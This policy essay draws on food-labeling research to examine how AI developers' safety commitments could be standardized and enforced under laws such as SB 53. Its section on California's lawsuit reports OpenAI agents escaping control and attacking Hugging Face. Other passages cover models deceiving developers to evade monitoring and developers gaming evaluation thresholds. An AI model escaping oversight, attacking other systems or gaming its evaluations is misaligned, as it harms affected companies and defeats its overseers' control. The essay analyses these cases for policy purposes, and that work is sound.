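*Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) tracked sales of breakfast cereal to 524,000 regular Walmart customers in Chile. Sales of labeled cereals fell by 26.4% relative to unlabeled ones. The researchers also asked 1,500 people in Argentina to estimate the calories in each cereal without seeing a label. The labels worked mainly when they gave shoppers new information. Cereals that people had thought were low in calories lost about 40% of their sales when they received a label, while the drop for cereals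 already thought to be high in calories faded within six months.

Manufacturers also changed their recipes. In 2016, 55 cereals were above the calorie limit. By 2018, 13 of them had come down to the limit or below it, with eight right at the limit. Nine of the 27 cereals above the sugar limit also came down, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams.

A cereal with 23 grams of sugar needs a label and one with 22 grams does not, though the second is hardly healthier. Companies were clearly aiming to get just under the limit, but they had to remove sugar to do so, and the average sugar content of cereals, weighted by earlier sales revenue, fell by 11.5%. In the researchers' economic model, consumers gained 70% more from the labels when companies could change prices and recipes than when they did not respond.

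The model also suggests that a regulator should set the limit lower than it would just to inform shoppers, because companies then have to change their products more to avoid a label. Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle extended the research to other foods in *Food Labeling Policies* and found that products clustered more closely at the limits for some types of food than for others, probably because some recipes cost more to change.

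Chile tightened its limits in 2018 and again in 2019, so researchers could see whether companies would stop changing their products once they had met the first ones. *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages* (Reyes, Taillie and colleagues, 2020) found that the share of best-selling products above at least one of the first limits fell from 51% to 44%. Most of the changes were close to the limits. *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages* (Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues, 2025) then measured products from every phase against the final limits, which for solid food include 275 calories and 10 grams of sugar.

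| Share of products above the final limit | Before the law | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 34.0% | 33.2% | 25.4% | 23.5% |
| Sodium | 33.6% | 26.6% | 26.1% | 23.0% |
| Saturated fat | 27.7% | 27.1% | 23.5% | 23.0% |
| Calories | 35.3% | 38.0% | 31.8% | 32.2% |
| At least one of these | 70.8% | 63.4% | 54.5% | 52.5% |

The sugar figures are what one would expect if companies did only what the current limit required. The share of products above the final sugar limit barely changed in the first phase, then fell by about eight percentage points after the limits tightened. The share of solid foods above the final calorie limit, however, was almost the same in 2020 as before the law.

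Neither study can show that the labels caused these changes. The law also banned advertising labeled foods to children and selling them in schools, which gave companies further reasons to avoid a label.

### How several grams of trans fat become zero

US law requires food companies to state how much trans fat a serving contains. If the amount is below half a gram, companies must list it as zero, according to the eCFR, the official online edition of federal rules. From half a gram up to five grams, they round to the nearest half gram.

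A serving is the amount people customarily eat at one time, and companies generally have to work it out from official reference amounts. However, when a single item weighs between 50% and 67% of the reference amount, they may count either one item or two as a serving.

Suppose the reference amount for a cookie is 30 grams and a company sells 18-gram cookies that each contain 0.3 grams of trans fat. One cookie is 60% of the reference amount, so the company may choose.

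| Declared serving | Trans fat in the serving | Amount on the label |
|---|---|---|
| One cookie | 0.3 g | 0 g |
| Two cookies | 0.6 g | 0.5 g |

Someone who eats four of these cookies consumes 1.2 grams of trans fat, and a box of 20 contains 6 grams. If the serving size were one cookie, the label would comply with the rule while listing zero. Mozaffarian warned in a Washington Times report (2007) that many people eat two or three servings at a time. The rule matters less now that US regulators have phased out partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat.

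Harm thresholds in safety frameworks also depend on units. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework counts more than 50 deaths from a single incident as severe harm. If ten incidents killed 40 people each, none of them would meet that definition, although 400 people would have died. OpenAI may have had good reasons for counting by incident, but a commitment record should show the unit next to the number so that readers don't mistake a limit per incident for a limit on total harm.

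### Labels that companies can leave off

Australia and New Zealand use a voluntary label, the Health Star Rating, which scores food from half a star to five stars. *Lopsided labelling* covers 21,197 products on sale in Australia in 2023 and reports that the label appeared on 61% of those that would earn five stars and only 16% of those that would earn half a star. In theory, the label should be more common, because shoppers should suspect any product without stars, which gives almost every company a reason to show its rating.

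The governments wanted the label on 70% of eligible products by November 2025. Food Ministers' Meeting (2026) reported that it was on 39% in Australia and 36% in New Zealand, and a majority of ministers asked the food standards agency to draft a proposal to make the label compulsory. Health Star Rating's *Proposal on mandating the HSR system* estimates that this work will take 12 to 18 months, so ministers are unlikely to decide before 2027.

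Companies also prefer some kinds of label to others. Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan cite a British comparison of two voluntary labels after two years. The food industry's own label, which gave only numbers, was on 62% of products, while a label with red, amber and green ratings was on 30%. This is a reason to be wary of a format for safety commitments that developers design by themselves, since they might favor one that lists facts about their policies without showing which promises are weak.

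A voluntary format for AI developers would probably attract those with the firmest commitments first. A missing record would be easier to notice than a missing star rating on a packaged food, because there are only about a dozen frameworks but thousands of packaged foods. But that helps only if someone with influence over developers, such as a government buyer, treats a missing record as a bad sign.

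### The dispute over restaurant grades

For years, the most encouraging evidence on disclosure came from Los Angeles County, which began giving restaurants hygiene grades in January 1998. In 2003, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had improved, customers had responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20%.

The last finding came from two comparisons, one between Los Angeles and the rest of California and the other between foodborne illnesses and other digestive disorders. The basic idea is:

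effect of grades = (change in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

The second bracket removes anything that affected all digestive admissions in Los Angeles, such as a change in how hospitals admitted patients. The method works only if foodborne illness in Los Angeles would otherwise have followed the same trend as it did in the rest of the state.

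*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that hygiene grades probably did not cause the fall in salmonella cases in Southern California. A large outbreak linked to eggs had struck the region in the mid-1990s, and cases were already falling when grading began. Orange County was part of the outbreak but did not grade its restaurants.

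| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1997 | 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County | 20.0 | 16.1 | −19.5% |
| Orange County | 20.3 | 12.0 | −40.8% |

Ho and colleagues then reran the original analysis as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998, though none had. This produced an "effect" about the same size as the one in Los Angeles.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion but conceded that the decline in Los Angeles was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. That seems unlikely to explain a larger drop in Orange County than in Los Angeles, or a decline that began before the grades. The claim that grades prevented illness therefore looks weak. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection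 scores and customers, which may well be right.

Better restaurant inspection scores are weaker evidence of improvement than better health outcomes, because inspectors assign the scores. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012), which covers more than 700,000 inspections, found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Higher completeness scores for commitment records would have the same weakness, since they could reflect safer conduct, better form-filling or more generous reviewers.

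### Box-ticking without dishonesty

Companies can treat a form as a box-ticking exercise even when all their answers are true. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how rewarding an easily measured task can draw effort away from one that is harder to measure.

Suppose a developer's safety team has ten weeks to divide between completing commitment records and searching a model for unexpected dangers. Outsiders can count only the records. The first week of searching is worth $100,000 to the developer, and the first week on records is worth $65,000. For both tasks, each further week is worth $10,000 less than the one before.

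1. The team gives each week to whichever task is worth more at that point. It spends seven weeks searching and three on records.
2. A customer then offers a bonus of $40,000 for each week's output of records. The first week on records is now worth $105,000, the second $95,000, and so on. The team moves to five weeks on each task.
3. Suppose the public gains $300,000 from a week of searching and $100,000 from a week on records. The public's gain was (7 × $300,000) + (3 × $100,000) = $2.4 million. It is now (5 × $300,000) + (5 × $100,000) = $2 million.

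The team produces two-thirds more records, and the public is worse off by a sixth.

This result depends on the two tasks competing for the same staff time. They may not compete much, since a developer with a few dozen commitments could perhaps complete its records in a few weeks a year. Completing the records could even improve the search, for example if a team tries to fill in a trigger field and realizes that it has no test for autonomy.

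Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a weak reward for the measured task, or none, can be better than a strong one. A customer who wants more than paperwork should therefore avoid paying much for completed records alone. A developer could also give the two tasks to different people, but a separate compliance office can do its job well without affecting anyone else's work.

### Compliance offices and codes of conduct

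The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to US civil rights laws, which banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), which draws on a survey of 346 organizations, she argued that many created equal-opportunity offices and written rules to show that they were paying attention to the law. Outsiders could see these changes, but hiring and promotion could stay much the same. In later work, Edelman and colleagues found that federal judges increasingly accepted such offices and rules as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

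Kimberly Krawiec made a similar argument about corporate crime in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). US law often treats companies more leniently if they have a compliance program. Krawiec found little evidence that codes of conduct and similar programs deterred misconduct, and suggested that many existed mainly to reduce the company's liability. The studies she relied on varied in quality, so they don't rule out that some programs work.

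Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity programs at 708 US workplaces in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Training was among the least effective ways to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making particular people responsible for results had the broadest effect. If the same holds for AI developers, the field that records who decides may influence conduct more than most other fields, provided it names someone with the power to delay a release.

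### What this could look like in commitment records

A developer could answer "yes" to a question about outside testing and never commission a test. OpenAI's promise on outside testing already allows this because it is discretionary. Like the equal-opportunity offices Edelman described, the "yes" would show attention to the subject without requiring anyone to act differently.

Results just below a threshold are more worrying for AI than for cereal. A cereal manufacturer that gets under a sugar limit has removed some sugar, but an AI developer can get under a capability threshold by testing less thoroughly, or by training the model on material that resembles the test, and the model may be just as dangerous as before. This can happen unintentionally, since a developer might stop looking for better ways to bring out a capability once the score is comfortably low.

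Outsiders would also have trouble detecting the pattern. Eight cereals at exactly 350 calories are hard to attribute to chance, but a developer may release only a few models a year. xAI's score of 49% on a dishonesty test with a limit of 50% could have been luck. A regulator that collected results from every developer over several years could judge better, if the tests were similar enough to combine.

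Developers might also converge on the minimum. If the lowest acceptable entry for reviewing a framework were "once a year", a developer that now promises a review every six months might see little point in continuing. The research on food labels doesn't establish that this would happen, because it mostly concerns products that started above a limit and came down. But AI developers watch each other. Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI may lower its safeguards after a competitor's release. Common fields would make it easier for developers to see which promises their rivals hadn't made.

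### Five remedies and their costs

A schema could include "no commitment" as an explicit answer, so that developers would not need to disguise a missing promise as a vague one. The main drawback is that fewer developers might publish records, because the answer looks bad. Similarly, food companies mostly left the label off products with low star ratings. "No commitment" could also become respectable once several large developers have chosen it. This remedy would work best if developers were required to publish a record.

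Graded answers would reduce the number of empty "yes" entries. A scale for outside testing might look like this:

| Grade | What the developer promises |
|---|---|
| 0 | No commitment |
| 1 | Outside testing when the developer considers it appropriate |
| 2 | Outside testing before every release of a model that meets the threshold |
| 3 | The same, and the testers may publish their findings |

A graded scale would give a developer at grade 1 a reason to move up, which it lacks if grades 1 to 3 all count as "yes". But scorers would disagree more about which grade a promise deserves. Wang's team already disagreed on about a quarter of its yes-or-no scores for the White House commitments. A scale may also put less pressure on developers than a single cut-off. Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan report that Australia's ten-step rating had little or no effect on recipes, while Chile's warning labels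 had a substantial effect, though Chile's labels, unlike Australia's, were compulsory.

The third remedy is to require a link to evidence for every claim that a developer has kept a promise. When a food contains both added and natural sugar, US rules generally require the manufacturer to keep records that support the added-sugar figure on the label, because the two can be hard to tell apart in the finished product. An AI developer could likewise have to link to a dated test report, a contract with an outside tester or an access log.

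This would probably do more than the other remedies to tie records to what developers actually do, but it would also be the most expensive. Some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors, so the developer would have to give auditors private access to it. Someone would also have to read the evidence, because a link to a thin or irrelevant document looks the same in a database as a link to a good one.

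Developers could also have to explain some answers in prose. Explanations would be most useful where a fixed answer leaves out a judgment call, such as when a test result falls just short of a threshold. The developer would describe how hard it tried to bring out the capability and why it trusts the result. A schema could require this for any score within, say, ten percentage points of the threshold, although some developers might then aim for scores just outside that range. Prose is harder to compare than fixed answers, and companies tend to reuse explanations that caused no trouble the first time. Language models also make plausible explanations easy to produce, so it would be better to ask for a few explanations that reviewers will read than to add a text box to every field.

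Finally, the people who maintain the schema could revise it on a published schedule, raising the minimum entries in a commitment record. Chile wrote its tighter limits into the law from the start, so companies knew that a cereal with 22 grams of sugar would need a label again within a few years.

Revision makes it harder to compare records over time, but Rebolledo and colleagues dealt with this by applying the final limits to every year. Researchers could rescore old commitment records in the same way if developers kept them available. The larger problem is that each revision gives developers another chance to argue for weaker terms. A fixed schedule may also be too slow. Chile took three years to introduce its limits, whereas Anthropic issued five versions of its framework in about five months of 2026. The maintainers would need a way to make urgent changes between scheduled revisions, with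 rules strict enough to stop anyone from using it to quietly loosen a requirement.

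## Enforcing commitments in law

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and a developer that broke one risked little more than bad publicity. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine the largest developers for breaking their own frameworks. Whether it can do so in practice depends on how clearly the developer wrote the commitment and what the state can find out about what happens inside the company.

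### How SB 53 binds developers to their own frameworks

The main duties in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, fall on "large frontier developers". *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines these as developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework.

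SB 53 requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The law does not specify what the approach must be. A developer that wrote "we use outside testers where appropriate" would probably meet the outside testing requirement.

SB 53 also lets developers change their frameworks. They must review them at least once a year and, after a material change, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't forbid weaker commitments or require advance notice of them. A developer could apparently follow a new version for several weeks while the public still has the old one, and the statute does not settle which version binds it in the meantime. A commitment record with an effective date would at least show the gap between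 a change taking effect and its publication.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances, but this exemption covers only statements. A developer that honestly misread its own framework might escape a penalty for claiming to have complied and still face one for the breach.

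The ban on misleading statements matters for companies with two frameworks, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The duty to comply probably applies only to the document that a company publishes to satisfy the statute. The ban has no such limit, so it could cover a false claim in a voluntary policy.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just large enough for the penalties to apply, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law does not define what counts as a single violation, so a developer that released a model without three promised safeguards might have committed one violation or three. If each promise had its own identifier, the state could more easily argue for three, which is one reason developers might resist the format.

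The legislature found that "standardized" and "objective" reporting was necessary, but it set no format for frameworks and gave no agency express power to set one.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to resemble California's law. The table compares both state laws with the European Union's rules.

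| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework and comply with it | Broadly the same | Assess and reduce severe risks; companies that sign the code do this through a framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
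| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties in force; fines possible since August 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same model. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on putting SB 53 into practice, identifies Illinois and New York as the states SB 53 has already inspired.

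The EU's code of practice is voluntary but has some legal force. A developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act, while one that does not sign has to do so another way. Breaking the code is not in itself a breach of the Act, but a developer that breaks it loses its easiest defense. The European Commission also has to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

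Definitions can decide whether any of these laws applies. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty depends on one definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, which distributes Ruby software, and LawAI thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that US states and other countries still disagree on key definitions, and notes that such details have often delayed legislation.

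Congress could override the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that was circulating in June 2026. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a comprehensive federal bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic had still not passed by November 16. ARI accepts narrow preemption only if the federal law meets minimum conditions, including independent checks on developers.

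This uncertainty is a modest reason to use a shared format. If Congress replaced the state laws, developers would have to rewrite documents structured around SB 53, but they could reuse records of individual promises.

### What an enforcer has to prove

Suppose a large developer promised that outsiders would test every model before release if the developer rated it High in cybersecurity, and California believes the developer released such a model without an outside test. The state would need to establish most of the following facts.

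| What the state must show | What a commitment record supplies | What the state must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 covers the company | Its legal name | Its revenue and the computing power it used |
| The promise was in force | The text, version and effective date | Nothing, if old versions remain available |
| The model met the trigger | The conditions, and the default for an unclear test | The test results, including unpublished ones |
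| The deadline passed | The event or date that sets the deadline | When the developer released the model |
| The developer did not act | The required action, and the evidence expected | Contracts, reports, logs and messages |
| No exception applied | The list of exceptions | Whether the facts fit one of them |
| The violation was serious | Nothing | How long it lasted, what harm it risked and who knew |

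A good record would settle most of the second column before a case began, so the arguments would be about the third. That could save months, but it would not produce any test results. The record would also make it harder for a developer to claim in its defense that the promise meant something else.

SB 53 gives the state several ways to learn what happened inside a company. By default, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models. When they redact a published document, they must keep the removed information for five years. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations to the attorney general, and their employers may not retaliate.

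The evidence field of a record would make these powers more useful by identifying specific documents to demand, such as the outside tester's report on one model, dated before the model's release. Such a demand would be much harder to answer with a blog post, and less open to a long argument over scope, than a demand for everything a company holds on cybersecurity. If the developer had promised to keep the report, failure to produce it would also be evidence.

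### California's case against OpenAI

California's recent experience shows how hard those facts can be to get. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state's formal investigation of OpenAI concerns the attack on Hugging Face, while the office monitors the wider industry's compliance with California law. The investigation should not be read as a response to the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

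The California Attorney General served the subpoena at the end of September 2026 and sued on November 16. The attorney general alleges in the complaint that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

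The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all these incidents. It accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman described "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and said the suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major lab had identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

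The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The incident had not triggered SB 53's reporting rules, and Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state judged it to be below the threshold. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, theft of or tampering with model weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

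The fourth comes closest. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company may not meet that definition.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could defeat another party's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal closely matches the Hugging Face attack, so it might miss a different kind of incident, just as the current definition missed this one.

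The separate duty to comply with a framework does not depend on an incident. If OpenAI promised controls on internal testing in its framework but didn't apply them, the state could have a claim under SB 53 even though nobody was hurt. The state may still make that claim, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices and so lets plaintiffs rely on breaches of other statutes. It is unclear why the attorney general chose broader laws for the caption, but one advantage of a nuisance claim is that the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI promised anything.

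Deception law also applies to developers too small to be covered by SB 53. The usual test is whether a statement was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them, and the state often need not prove intent to deceive. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive practices law, among others. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and has also named chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant. That suit concerns ChatGPT, which the public uses. A promise about internal deployment on page 15 of a technical document is a weaker basis for such a claim, since few consumers will have read it.

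Private groups are trying the same route. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organizations ask a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but these groups are not asking for penalties. California courts have sometimes allowed such suits over statutes that give private parties no right to sue. If this suit succeeds, many more people may have a legal interest in developers' exact wording.

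### A browser signal with legal force

A short code can have legal force if a law specifies what it means. For example, Global Privacy Control is a browser setting that people can use to opt out of the sale or sharing of their data by each website they visit. The browser adds one line, `Sec-GPC: 1`, to its requests. California's privacy regulations require covered businesses to treat that line as a valid request to opt out.

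An earlier signal, Do Not Track, was nearly identical in form. California law required websites only to disclose how they responded to it, and most websites ignored the signal. W3C closed its Do Not Track working group in 2019. The results differed mostly because of the law, but regulators still had to enforce it, which they never publicly did for P3P.

| Company | Year | Amount | What California alleged about the signal |
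|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | 2022 | $1.2 million | Ignored it |
| Healthline | 2025 | $1.55 million | Kept sharing data with advertisers after people opted out |
| Tractor Supply | 2025 | $1.35 million | Did not honor it |
| Disney | 2026 | $2.75 million | Applied it to one device, even when the user had logged in to an account |

Each case also involved other alleged failings, so the amounts don't reflect ignoring the signal alone. All four ended in a settlement or an agreed fine, and the companies had little room to dispute what `1` meant. The Disney case depended on the signal's scope, but the regulations also covered that. They apply the signal to the browser or device and, if the business knows who is using it, to that person.

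Compliance with the signal was also fairly easy to investigate, unlike the security of model weights. Anyone can turn the signal on, visit a website and see whether data still goes to advertisers.

Global Privacy Control has one value and one meaning, and a person sends it to a company that has to obey it. In a commitment record, a developer would describe its own duty in many fields. California's success with the signal is therefore good evidence that law can give force to a machine-readable statement, but weaker evidence that companies will write such statements against their own interests.

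### Whether liability makes developers promise less

Under SB 53, a developer that breaks a precise promise can owe a penalty, while one that made a vague promise, or none, may owe nothing for the same conduct. If a format made every promise easier to prove in court, company lawyers would naturally advise making fewer of them.

There are already signs of this. Anthropic keeps its more detailed promises in a voluntary policy, separate from the document it wrote for the law, and OpenAI qualified its use of risk tiers with "where appropriate and practicable". Neither example proves that liability was the reason, since both companies were also revising their frameworks for other reasons. But both are what one would expect under a law that punishes developers for breaking promises without requiring them to make specific ones.

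Vagueness does not protect a developer completely. A company that advertises its safety but does very little can still mislead the public, and a court may interpret an ambiguous promise against the company. With a precise promise, a developer knows what it has to do and can prove that it did it. Companies that intend to keep their word may value this more than the freedom to argue later about what they promised. Regulators have more reason to worry about companies that want to keep their options open, which value precision less.

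The law can set the minimum content of developers' safety commitments. If every large developer had to promise outside testing before releasing a model above a given threshold, none could reduce its liability by omitting that promise. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes something close to this through federal standards. The government would do most of the checking at first. Accredited private verifiers would take on part of it later, and in the final phase one verifier would be assigned to each area of risk.

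*Trust but Verify* explains that in SB 53 California instead left the design of risk management to the companies, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gave public bodies the job of verifying their claims. A legislature that wrote minimum safeguards in 2025 might well have chosen the wrong ones. The drawback is that companies that make the fewest claims give public bodies the least to verify.

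A required minimum could become the most that anyone promises, so the state also needs to reward promises that go further. It could reduce penalties for a developer that quickly reports and corrects its own breach. SB 53 already ties the size of a penalty to the severity of the breach, which leaves room for this. The reduction should depend on the report and the correction, not on complete records. Otherwise a developer could earn leniency through paperwork alone, as employers did by creating equal-opportunity offices.

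### When precision pays

The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow analyzed the choice between precise and general laws in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He defines a rule as a law whose content is set before anyone acts, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, and a standard as one whose content is decided afterwards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Rules take more work to write because someone has to settle the answer in advance, while standards take more work to use because every driver has to predict the answer and every court has to determine it.

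Kaplow concludes that rules are better when the same question comes up often, since the cost of writing the rule is then spread over many uses. Where situations are rare and differ from one another, most of the effort of writing a rule would be wasted. In simplified form, a rule pays if:

number of uses × saving per use > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose a precise definition of "large-scale internal deployment" would cost $500,000 in expert work and consultation, and technical change would make it useless after two years. Each developer would have to decide four times a year whether a model met the definition, and having it would save $20,000 in legal advice and argument each time.

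1. If one developer writes the definition for itself, it uses it eight times and saves $160,000. The definition is not worth writing.
2. If twelve developers share one, they use it 96 times and save $1.92 million. It is worth almost four times its cost.

The figures are invented, but the comparison supports a shared vocabulary over having each company draft precise terms on its own. It also shows that a precise definition of an event that may never happen, such as a model copying itself to another company's servers, would be used too rarely to justify drafting it.

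| Question | How often it comes up | Better form |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer publish a risk tier? | Every release | Rule |
| When must it explain a change to its framework? | Every revision | Rule |
| What training does a "novice" have? | Every biological assessment | Rule, with a shared definition |
| Are the safeguards sufficient? | Every release, but the facts differ | Standard, with named evidence |
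| How should it respond to a new kind of incident? | Rarely | Standard, with a named decision-maker and deadline |

Kaplow's argument also fits the Hugging Face case. The definition of a critical safety incident is close to a rule because it specifies numbers and kinds of harm, and the first serious breakout did not meet it. California then turned to the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, which are standards. A state with only rules would have had no law to apply. Rules are still useful for late reports, because under standards alone the state would have to argue each one from first principles.

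The analysis assumes that whoever writes the rule wants a good one, which is another reason not to leave the definitions to developers. If a definition counted a deployment as large-scale only when the model had more users than the company had employees, the precise wording would keep that loophole open until someone revised the rule.

### If the record and the prose conflict

A developer that publishes both a prose framework and a set of records will eventually contradict itself. Always letting the records prevail would be as risky as always favoring the prose, because a developer could put a weaker promise in a file that few people open. This rule might also discard a legitimate qualification that did not fit the records' fields.

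If both texts are binding, as the experience with P3P suggests they should be, the developer must in practice satisfy the stricter one. Suppose a framework requires safeguards once a model's cyber capability is High, while its record requires them only if the model also has long-range autonomy. The developer would have to apply the safeguards to any model with High cyber capability, whether or not it was autonomous. California's privacy regulations use a similar approach. If a person's browser sends the opt-out signal but their settings on a website allow the sale of their data, the business must treat the signal as valid. It may then tell the person about the conflict and ask what they want.

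Sometimes neither text is clearly stricter. For example, the record might name the chief executive as the decision-maker, while the prose names a committee. A court would then have to ask what a reasonable reader would have understood, and it could resolve any remaining doubt against the developer, as courts often do with the party that drafted a contract.

This approach penalizes clerical errors harshly, and developers could respond by filling in as little as possible. US securities regulators had the same worry when they began to require coded financial statements in 2009. Until 2014, they limited a company's liability for errors in the codes if it had tried in good faith to comply and corrected the errors promptly after learning of them. A similar grace period would suit commitment records, but corrections should apply only to later releases so that developers can't use them to escape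 promises that have become inconvenient.

The best way to deal with conflicts may be to have only one text. Since 2018, US regulators have moved companies to a format that puts the codes inside the financial report itself, so that people and software use the same figure. A safety framework could work the same way, with each commitment written as an ordinary sentence on a web page and invisible labels marking its trigger, deadline and exceptions. A label could still be wrong, but it would stay attached to its sentence, and a reader who suspected an error could compare the two in one place.

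### Who could require a format

California's legislature is the most obvious candidate to require a shared vocabulary, because SB 53 already covers many of the largest developers. A short amendment could require frameworks to state each commitment in prescribed fields. The statute already prescribes a few fields for incident reports, which must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the event involved internal use. The Office of Emergency Services, which runs the reporting system, could ask developers to cite the commitments an incident affected.

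By January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also review the definitions of "frontier model" and two related terms and recommend any updates. It has to consider whether people outside the company could verify that a definition applies. The review doesn't cover terms such as "novice", but the same test would be sensible for every entry in a shared vocabulary.

The EU may be able to act sooner, since the AI Act already requires developers to publish a summary of their training data using a template from the EU's AI Office. The safety framework has no such template, but the Commission could encourage one when it next revises the code of practice. Signatories would probably accept a template more readily than new duties. A template that only rearranged existing promises would also be easier to agree on than one that defined thresholds.

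Courts could require one company at a time to use a set format for its commitments. Sephora's settlement required it to report to the attorney general on its efforts to honor Global Privacy Control. Barmann notes that California wants a court order to stop OpenAI's risky testing. If the state wins or settles, it could ask that OpenAI list its commitments on internal testing, each with a trigger, a deadline and a named piece of evidence, and report on them regularly. The requirement would bind only OpenAI, but it would give legislators a working example, including real disputes over what belongs in each field.
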